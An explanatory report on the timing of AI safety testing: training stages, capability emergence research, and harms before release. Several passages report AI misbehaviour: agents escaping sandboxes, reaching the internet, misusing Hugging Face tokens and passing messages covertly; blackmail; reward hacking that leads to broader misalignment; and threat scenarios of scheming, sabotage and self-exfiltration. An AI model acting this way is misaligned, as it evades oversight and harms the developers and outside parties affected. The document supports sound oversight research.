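# When should an AI model become open to safety review? Testing during development and before release

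## What stages does a model pass through before release?

Safety testing of an AI model is the search for abilities or behaviour that could cause serious harm, ideally before people come to rely on the model. The models at issue are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can now write software, find security flaws and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most testing so far has come shortly before release, when a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI first lets anyone outside the company use the model. Starting earlier is difficult in practice because reviewers have to know which model they are examining, and there has to be a trigger, an event or measurement that starts the duty to notify, test or submit to review. Neither is settled while a model is under development, because the model changes until release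 and often after it.

Much of the change before release happens in the weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model, also change. Refusal training alters the weights, while filters, monitoring, isolation and access limits work from outside. One product name can therefore cover several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, contains results for the final checkpoint with its safeguards, for earlier checkpoints, and for a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

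In an external review, people who do not work for the developer examine a model or the developer's handling of it. These reviewers need not have the power to block anything. The most familiar form is pre-release testing, which happens shortly before release, usually on a near-final checkpoint.

### From pre-training to general release

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest phase. The model learns to predict text and other data, which produces a series of checkpoints that can continue a passage but do not yet behave like an assistant. Normally only the developer's own technical staff can use them. Safeguards at this stage protect the weights from theft and filter the training data. The model has not been trained to refuse requests, so it would rarely refuse a skilled user who got hold of a checkpoint. One of the few outsiders who could see a model this early is an embedded evaluator,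 a reviewer who works inside the developer for a period with access to staff, checkpoints and records.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through software tools). Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Several versions of the model exist at this stage, including the helpful-only one. Training and safety teams use them, and the developer may give outside testers temporary access to a checkpoint. Because the model is already running code, the main safeguards are to keep it on isolated computers, or sandboxes, and to monitor what happens there. The isolation is imperfect. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts of Mythos Preview and found that the model had bypassed network restrictions and reached the internet in about 0.01%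 of training episodes. Anthropic also traced a January 2026 security incident to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Internal deployment begins when the developer's staff or systems use the model for practical work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that their safeguards and permissions may differ from those of released versions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for example, describes Mythos Preview working on research, model training, security and the company's own safeguards. The model sometimes worked without frequent human interaction, though it did not have permission to manage access controls. Few customers would give a new model that much access. Anthropic's safeguards for this use were sandboxes, classifiers that block certain actions, AI-assisted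 checks on proposed code changes, and automated review of logs after the event.

A limited release lets selected partners use the model, not just examine a checkpoint as reviewers do. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied heavily on partner selection, vetting partners and restricting them by contract to cybersecurity work. Its classifiers monitored for cyber misuse but did not block suspicious exchanges, because blocking would have hampered the defenders the release was meant for. Filters against help with chemical and biological weapons did run in real time, with exemptions under access controls.

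General release opens the model to the public, either as a service or as weights to download. A service can have the full set of safeguards, including blocking filters. Downloaded weights include only the safeguards trained into the model, and users can try to train those away. For future general releases of models with strong cyber skills, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and many or most high-risk requests that also have legitimate purposes. Some safeguards work only once a model has many users. For its most capable models, Anthropic retains usage data for a period because some forms of misuse show up only across many requests.

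The model also changes after general release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) described the two as configurations of a single new model, and a later correction to the card mentions a prior version of the safeguards. Public terms do exist for this part of a model's life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classifies models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. All four terms apply to models that customers have already had, so an outsider could not learn from them that staff had begun using a new checkpoint daily.

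The order above is a simplification, because the stages overlap. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely while post-training continued, and some outside pilot users also had versions that predated important rounds of training. This overlap makes internal deployment harder to define. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the developing organisation. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject the "exclusively" condition. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks such as AI research, model evaluation or the generation of training data, whether or not customers can use it too. Under Stix and colleagues' definition, a duty attached to internal deployment would lapse when the first customer gained access, even if the model was still helping to train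 its successor.

Some models never reach the later stages. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number to be used only inside the developer, possibly for as long as they are in use, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with no plan for general release. Many others remain research prototypes, which are models or checkpoints that the developer is still studying or improving and has not decided to offer to anyone outside. The label describes the developer's intentions rather than the model's current use, so a research prototype can already be writing production code for the developer's staff.

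### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A reviewer may ask what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well the safeguards work. In its risk update, Anthropic explains why it keeps these questions separate. A model causes harm by its own action only if it attempts a harmful act and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic therefore estimated the chance of an attempt separately from the chance that monitoring and security would fail to stop it, and used evidence about the model's covert abilities in both estimates. When a developer sets out such reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe, the argument is called a safety case.

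Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had released by nearly every measure, but thought it likely posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour of any of them. People trust a more capable model with more, and it does more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

A model's capabilities first build up during pre-training, and tests can detect them in rough form from early checkpoints. During the training of Mythos Preview, signs of capability were strong enough for Anthropic to add a new review before internal use. Test results depend on the model's weights, on elicitation (the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or extra training, to bring out the most a model can do), and on the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts). Outside testers who examined an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview ran into limits on time and on the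 amount of text the model could process, and Anthropic presents their results as a lower bound.

It is harder to say when a model's tendencies form. Some have roots in pre-training. Anthropic believes that its models have committed blackmail in agentic settings because of patterns learned at that stage, which later training did not weaken enough. But a pre-trained model has no fixed role. Post-training first gives it the habits of the assistant that staff and customers will use, and each further round can change them. All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, before some of the training that proved most effective at correcting the model. An assessment of a model's tendencies can therefore become outdated within weeks, because further training can make them better or worse.

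An assessment can also be wrong at the time it is made. Before opening Mythos Preview to general internal use, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour surfaced only later, in monitored internal use. According to Anthropic, the check missed it because the automated tester struggled to simulate very long working sessions, the worst acts were rare, a small test group could not supply the variety of real use, and the one-day window drew attention to blatant failures. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. The 24-hour check still has some value, and Anthropic intends to repeat it, but a clean result from a day's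 testing is weak evidence about rare conduct over long tasks.

Different safeguards start at different stages. Weight security and sandboxes are in place during training, refusal training happens in post-training, and monitoring of staff use starts with internal deployment. The filters meant for customers can be tested realistically only once the developer has assembled the version it will release. A reviewer at internal deployment therefore cannot tell whether those filters will work, but can examine the safeguards that matter at that stage. Charnock and colleagues describe one such review, in which David Rein of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

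### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic's documents give most of the public dates in this model's history. The system card covers internal use, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the limited release, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the wider one. The month of the outside evaluation comes from METR, which measured an early version of the model for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running comparison of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The last entry comes from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

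| Date in 2026 | Event | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes the first early version available for internal use, after the 24-hour review | When pre-training ended and post-training began |
| March | METR evaluates an early version | When each outside tester received a checkpoint |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces a limited release to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | When the first partner gained access |
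| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations | When each of them passed the security requirements and could start |
| 9 June | Anthropic lists the model as deprecated | How many of the new organisations had used it by then |

Anthropic announced the limited release six weeks after its staff first used the model. METR evaluated the model during that period, at least five days after internal use began. Anthropic itself conducted the review that preceded internal use.

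The most important gap concerns outsiders' first use of the model. On 7 April Anthropic wrote that many partners had already been using it "for several weeks", and the risk update confirms that internal use came first. Partners therefore first got access between 24 February and 7 April, probably in March. Published sources don't show whether METR's evaluation came before or after that, or which checkpoint the earliest partners had.

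That date matters because rules depend on it. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and Anthropic published one on 7 April. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the duty probably arose weeks earlier, when the launch partners got access. The policy in force did not define public deployment, so the claim is hard to prove or dismiss, though it is difficult to see why 40 additional organisations would count as the public if Apple, Google and Microsoft did not. The US executive order of 2 June also treats limited release as a separate stage. Mondaq reports that the order provides for voluntary government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. Outsiders could not apply that timetable to Mythos Preview because they do not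 know which day it first went to partners.

The June dates show the opposite problem, in which a model's name goes out of date while the programme continues. Anthropic announced the wider access on 2 June and deprecated the model a week later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it and names a replacement. Some of the 150 organisations may have gone straight to a successor. By October the partners' programme offered Claude Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

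## How early do dangerous capabilities and behaviours appear?

The public dates for Mythos Preview show roughly when people gained access to the model, but not when it first became able to find and exploit software flaws. Even a developer may not know precisely when that happened, because the loss, the figure developers follow most closely during training, does not measure any particular skill.

### Why loss falls smoothly while success can jump

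A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of 90%, the loss on that token is about 0.105, and at 99% it is about 0.010. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss falls gradually during training and also from smaller models to larger ones. Researchers describe the second trend with scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation.

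Most tasks that worry safety researchers take many steps, and a mistake in one step can ruin the rest. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. It then completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. For a 32-step task, raising the model's reliability on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the task from about 3% (0.90^32) to about 72% (0.99^32).

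The same formula gives the length of task a model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that success falls to a chosen rate s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The results for s = 1/2 are as follows.

| Reliability of each step | Success on a 32-step task | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 7 |
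| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

A tester who gives an early checkpoint 50 attempts at the 32-step task will see no successes about 96% of the time if the model has an 80% chance of completing each step. At 90% per step, the tester will see none about one time in six. But the same model already looks competent if the tester scores each step separately.

Sinha and colleagues found that the formula's assumptions are too simple for real models. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, which required neither planning nor outside knowledge. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. Some of the decline came from the growing length of the text. The rest came from what the researchers call self-conditioning, in which errors in the record of earlier turns lead a model to make more errors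 later. They showed this effect by planting errors in the record. Assuming a constant p therefore overestimates how well many models do on long tasks, while assuming that a model never corrects itself underestimates it. The formula explains how a jump can happen, but it would predict any given model's performance poorly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about such jumps began with comparisons between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, arithmetic with three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 floating-point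 operations (the basic calculations used to measure compute). The scores of Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23. In another, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers wondered whether the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, a similar kind of model trained with more compute, later managed the task.

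If dangerous skills behaved like this, a clean result from a smaller model would offer little reassurance about the next one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives a five-digit answer no credit if one digit is wrong, which is the p^t problem again. When the researchers rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many digits were wrong, the improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the small models performed above chance under the original scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

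Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores stayed flat, but they pointed out that this couldn't be used to predict the scale at which scores would start to change. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) then used checkpoints to test the claim about scoring. They measured both accuracy and the probability that the model gave to the right answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on a second exam called C-Eval. Even on the gradual measures, performance began to improve only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

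The critics' best point for safety purposes is that recording partial progress gives testers a warning they would miss if they recorded only complete success. The jump to complete success may still be dangerous, because somebody attacking a hospital's network needs an exploit that works. A model that gets 29 of 32 steps right may be of little use to that attacker until it can also do the last three.

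Since 2025, researchers have brought new evidence to the dispute by training the same model many times from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and often the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched suddenly from failure to success. The two groups remained visible under a continuous score, so the scoring method cannot fully explain the sudden change.

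Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with a real language model, Qwen2.5, by resetting part of its last layers and continuing its training 80 times for each mixture of data. With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs of the half-billion-parameter version failed even to answer in the required format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. Resetting a trained model is only a substitute for 80 separate pre-training runs, which would take more compute, and half a billion parameters (weights) is tiny by current standards. Still, the result bears on how much a developer, who normally trains a frontier model only once at full size, can learn from a smaller model in the same family. If success partly depends on the random seed, a single small model that fails a test may just have had an unlucky seed.

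### What successive checkpoints show

To study when capabilities appear within one training run, researchers need models with many published checkpoints, such as the Pythia family, because comparing models of different sizes does not show this timing directly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints per run. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. They looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct.

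Some of the smallest models never learned the task. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Similar jumps appeared on three other tasks, including identifying which person in a sentence was the indirect object.

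The researchers also looked for the cause of the jump. A model uses attention to draw on earlier words, and each model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. At the jump, certain heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating it on the words that mattered. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the missing performance, so much of what it needed was already in place. A tester working at the time could not have done this, because the patterns came from a checkpoint that did not yet exist.

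A warning sign inside the model would be more useful. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested one on five Pythia suites. Before a model can copy repeated sequences, some of its early attention heads learn to attend to the previous token. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, this precursor was roughly ten times its baseline, while copying was still negligible. By the next saved checkpoint, copying was fully developed. In four of the five suites, the precursor gave a warning one to eight checkpoints earlier than the best possible threshold on loss. The precursor and loss both did better than the preregistered predictions, and loss gave one checkpoint of real warning.

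The jump in copying appeared at the same point in all five suites, about 2.1 billion tokens, which the preprint attributes to their shared training settings. The spacing of the checkpoints may have contributed. Pythia's developers saved one copy at step 512 (about 1.07 billion tokens) and the next at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion). Copying could have appeared at any point between them, so differences in timing among the suites would not have shown. A larger obstacle to using the method on dangerous skills is that it requires knowing which internal pattern comes before the skill. Researchers already knew this for copying, but a tester worried about cyberattacks would have to find the pattern first.

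*ZGCM-1* (2026) covers a wider range of skills in a newer open model, built for mathematics and search. The developers tested 54 checkpoints between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion tokens of pre-training. They kept the harness and settings fixed and gave the checkpoints no post-training, so the curves reflect changes in the pre-trained model alone. Noise can easily look like a jump on three of the tests, which had only 50 questions each, so that one question moved the score by two points. With a score near 50%, the standard error is about seven points on 50 questions, compared with just over one point on the 1,425 questions from MMLU. The developers averaged groups of five checkpoints for their summary and advise readers to trust only the overall trend on the three small tests.

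None of these checkpoint studies measured a hazard. They cover copying, grammar, general knowledge and mathematics, mostly in models far smaller than the ones developers now release. System cards do report hazard tests, but the versions of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's card differ in both safeguards and training. Tracking how a hazard such as skill at exploiting software grows during training would require the *ZGCM-1* design, with the same questions, the same harness, and checkpoints that differ only in how long they have trained.

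### Forecasting a capability

Developers can try to predict a skill instead of waiting for it to appear. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended this, along with earlier testing, and argued that developers should avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. To act on that advice, a developer needs an accurate forecast before the expensive part of training is over.

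Researchers can forecast a model's loss well, but their forecasts of its test scores are much worse. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why this happens on multiple-choice tests. They first measured the log probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, this figure followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share of questions with that correlation fell to 40% when they counted only the probability on the listed options, and fell again when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

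Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the wrong options too. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that are not on the list. It gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct answer 4% and that wrong answer 5%. It would get the question wrong, even though it has improved on the measure that scaling laws predict. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong answer.

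Most methods use an intermediate quantity to predict a test score from compute. With small-model proxies, a developer trains a series of small models by the same recipe as the large one, fits a curve to their loss on the task, and estimates the accuracy that corresponds to the large model's predicted loss. With observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, researchers instead infer a few underlying factors from the scores of existing models and use them to predict performance on other tasks.

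The record of such forecasts is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, or jumped. The trend also depended on details that a forecaster might think minor. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean scaling law in one research group's experiments and an irregular path in another's. The two groups used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome these difficulties.

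One newer method reduces the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on the checkpoints of open models, that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for conventional logistic scaling laws. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. This method suits a developer in the middle of a training run better than a forecast made from small models alone.

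A forecasting error of two percentage points is small for ordinary benchmarks, but it can decide the outcome on long tasks. If a forecaster expects 97% reliability per step and the model reaches 99%, its success rate on a 32-step task is 72% instead of the forecast 38%. A mean error over 66 tasks may also hide a large error on the one task that matters.

### What comes after pre-training

Forecasts from pre-training also leave out whatever the developer adds later, and some of those additions greatly improve strong models without helping weak ones. Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. In one early study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped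 only much larger ones, although other researchers soon used a different method to make the technique work in smaller models. Developers therefore cannot add a fixed allowance for post-training to an early checkpoint's score, because the gain depends on the checkpoint and on how much is known about training at the time.

Sinha and colleagues' running-total task gives some idea of how large the gains can be. Pre-training a bigger model helped. Among the models tested without written reasoning, larger ones stayed accurate for more turns, even where the smaller ones had near-perfect accuracy on the first. But the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A separate test measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, failed at four when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, the version of V3 trained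 to reason before answering, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

The difference between V3 and R1 has two sources that the comparison cannot separate. Reinforcement learning taught R1 to reason at length, and that reasoning uses more computation for each reply, known as inference compute. The distinction matters for dating a capability because reinforcement learning changes the weights at a known stage of training, whereas the same weights can do more whenever someone runs them with more inference compute. On this task, thinking models also avoided the self-conditioning that had worsened other models' performance and that larger model size alone had not fixed.

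Tools and the harness can have a similar effect without any training. The model that gets 90% of its steps right might run in a harness that can detect a failed step, for example because a program crashes, and let the model try once more. If the attempts are independent, both fail only one time in a hundred, so reliability per step rises to 99% and success on the 32-step task rises from 3% to 72%. Real failures are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a step will often misunderstand it again, so the true gain would be smaller. Retries help most where failure is easy to detect, as it often is in hacking and programming, and less in a biology laboratory, where a mistake may take days to show.

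### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Unwanted behaviour raises the same question about timing, and reinforcement learning is its main suspected cause. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend, such as making the test program report a pass without solving the problem. This is a nuisance on its own, but researchers also worry that a model that learns to cheat at coding may start to misbehave elsewhere, a pattern known as emergent misalignment.

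In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that discovered how to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic first gave the models knowledge of certain hacks, either by training them on invented documents that described the hacks or by explaining the hacks in the prompt. The models then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the hacks could beat. Training on the documents alone did not raise Anthropic's overall measure of misalignment, so the change came during reinforcement learning, after the models had begun to cheat.

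Outsiders had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For the version that used documents, they generated about 70,000, including fake news articles, blog posts and research papers. They then gave the models a short course of instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning on programming problems with three built-in hacks. As a control, they trained models in the same way with the hacks switched off.

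When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the misalignment results for the Olmo runs with documents alone. The overall score combines several tests, including one that measures how often a model frames a colleague.

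| Model and run | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% |

The models in these runs cheated consistently but did not consistently become more broadly misaligned. Most of the effect came from one test, on which two runs that differed only in their seed scored 65% and 39%. The smaller Olmo model had the highest misalignment scores, but its control run also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the cheating may not explain all of the rise. In a further set of runs, which accidentally combined documents and prompts, the larger GPT-OSS model's misalignment score fell. The replication supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's: reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour, depending on the model, the training and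 chance.

It also casts doubt on the timing, because in the larger model of each family the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, contrary to what Anthropic had found. At least some of the misalignment in those models must therefore have come from the documents, and real pre-training data may well contain text about reward hacking. Neither experiment shows when a model would find a hack without help, because both sets of researchers supplied the knowledge in advance.

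Golechha and colleagues ran the misalignment tests on every checkpoint for only one run. For each of the others, they picked a checkpoint by hand just after cheating had peaked. This is a sensible way to find out whether misalignment occurs, but it shows only the latest point at which it could have begun. In some of these runs, a reviewer could not have dated the change by reading the model's written reasoning, because the model worked through the problem honestly there and then submitted a hack. This mismatch was more common when the training included a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model.

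### What can be dated to a stage

These studies date copying in the Pythia models more precisely than any other ability. It appeared between 1.07 billion and 2.1 billion tokens into training, out of 300 billion, so within the first 1% of pre-training. Dating it required checkpoints saved before and after the change, and the same test at each. A developer could do the same for knowledge of a dangerous subject if it kept enough checkpoints and chose a fixed set of questions in advance.

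It is hard to say when skill at long tasks first appears. A checkpoint that fails a 32-step intrusion in March may complete it in June with a better harness and no further training. A developer can record only whether a checkpoint succeeded with a given set of tools and a given budget. Reward hacking is easier to date in these experiments, because the researchers could follow cheating rates step by step as they rose during reinforcement learning. The wider misbehaviour has no such clear starting point, and a model that recognises a test may hide it.

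Capabilities and tendencies may also differ in how long they last. Baherwani and colleagues found that their models did not lose an ability after acquiring it, but one of Golechha and colleagues' runs learned to cheat and then stopped. If larger models behave the same way, a dangerous capability found in an early checkpoint will probably still be there at release, whereas a harmful tendency may not.

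## What harm can a model do before it is released?

Before a model is released, thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, and it could pursue goals that its developer never intended. A dangerous ability therefore matters even in an early checkpoint. Testing just before release suits ordinary products such as cars, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. In a January 2025 essay, METR argued that powerful AI models are more like dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. METR still considered pre-release testing necessary, because it can prevent a lot of misuse by customers, but thought it did little about theft, misuse by employees or unintended goals. By August 2026, OpenAI was also warning that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more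 capable.

### Theft, insiders and the model itself

Theft is the first harm to become possible. A thief needs only a copy of the weights, so the risk begins during pre-training, with the first checkpoint worth stealing, even if nobody ever uses the model. A thief with enough skill and computing power could then do the post-training that the developer had not yet done. METR pointed out that training is harder to reverse than use. When a developer withdraws a model from customers or from its own staff, any misuse that depended on their access stops, but somebody can still steal the weights, even if the developer never trains the model again.

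Deleting the weights or locking them away would help, but only if the developer can find every copy. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during tests in July 2026, OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible and locked their weights. It then found another checkpoint from the same family, still handling a little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. Secrecy also gives some protection, as METR conceded, because thieves may not know that a model exists, but it keeps the public unaware too. METR gave the example of an image generator without safeguards, where people who don't know it exists have less reason to be suspicious of realistic photographs and are easier to fool.

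Insiders can misuse a model once it can do useful work for them. That normally happens in post-training, and many more people gain access at internal deployment. METR was concerned about employees misusing a model for ideological or practical reasons, and it doubted that society would want a few people to decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. Cutting off access ends this misuse, but it can't recover what an insider has already made or taken. Testing the model shows how much damage an insider could do, but to judge whether anyone is likely to do it, a reviewer would have to find out who has access, what they are allowed to use the model for, and who reads the logs.

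Stix and colleagues describe a much larger version of this danger in one of their two threat scenarios, where the insider is the company itself. A developer uses its best model to automate AI research, its scarcest and most valuable labour. Its next model arrives sooner and speeds up the research further, so the company pulls ahead of its competitors and has less reason to offer its best systems to customers. Without outsiders noticing, it could gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. This scenario is speculative, because it depends on automated research speeding up progress a great deal. It's also hard to see how any test of a model would prevent it, since nobody has to break a rule and the model works as intended. Switching the model off would not remove the lead the company had already gained.

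A model can act against its developer's intentions once it can take actions, usually when reinforcement learning with software tools begins. METR's examples were sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company, and persuading or coercing people to help it. In Stix and colleagues' other scenario, a model schemes, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. A developer that doesn't notice may put the model to work on AI research, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers. The model could then use the work staff gave it to build up access and resources, and it might influence later models.

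Stopping a scheming model would end its own activity but would not undo what it had already changed. A modest example, with no evidence of scheming, occurred on 19 July, when agents running a different internal OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems.

### How much developers use their own models

Insiders and misbehaving models become more dangerous as staff hand more work to AI, and outsiders rely largely on developers' own figures for how much work that is. In 2025, Stix and colleagues cited Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, described how the company's most capable systems were driving its internal research. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out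 well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

OpenAI also reported that every category of research activity it tracks had increased since the start of the year. But more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. All these figures are self-reported, and OpenAI itself set the goal, defined it and judged that it had met it.

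The number of staff with access to a model would be a poor measure of its danger. Only a few people at OpenAI used the model that led the July attack, and only for internal research. Yet ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 1,200 agents were involved, all of which should have been working in isolation.

### Incidents during training

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report released the same day trace the July attack back to training runs in May. OpenAI was then training several research models that it did not intend to release. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files on the internet, which it had no permission to reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake, and the agent kept looking for a way to reach the internet. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a data file,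 left a note in a shared store of software packages asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board.

By 26 May agents had reached the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research job found login tokens belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and used them without permission to create a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence that this incident was connected with the July attack, which came more than six weeks later.

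OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run, as did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it helped agents complete their tasks. This was reward hacking, as in the coding experiments that Golechha and colleagues replicated, but these agents could reach real computer systems.

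The training incident of 20 September did much less damage. According to OpenAI's report, quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent that was supposed to have search access only to a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot. It tested the chatbot by asking for the capital of France. After getting the correct answer, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked for other ways to reach the web. The only known effect outside OpenAI was that a chatbot service received questions it should not have.

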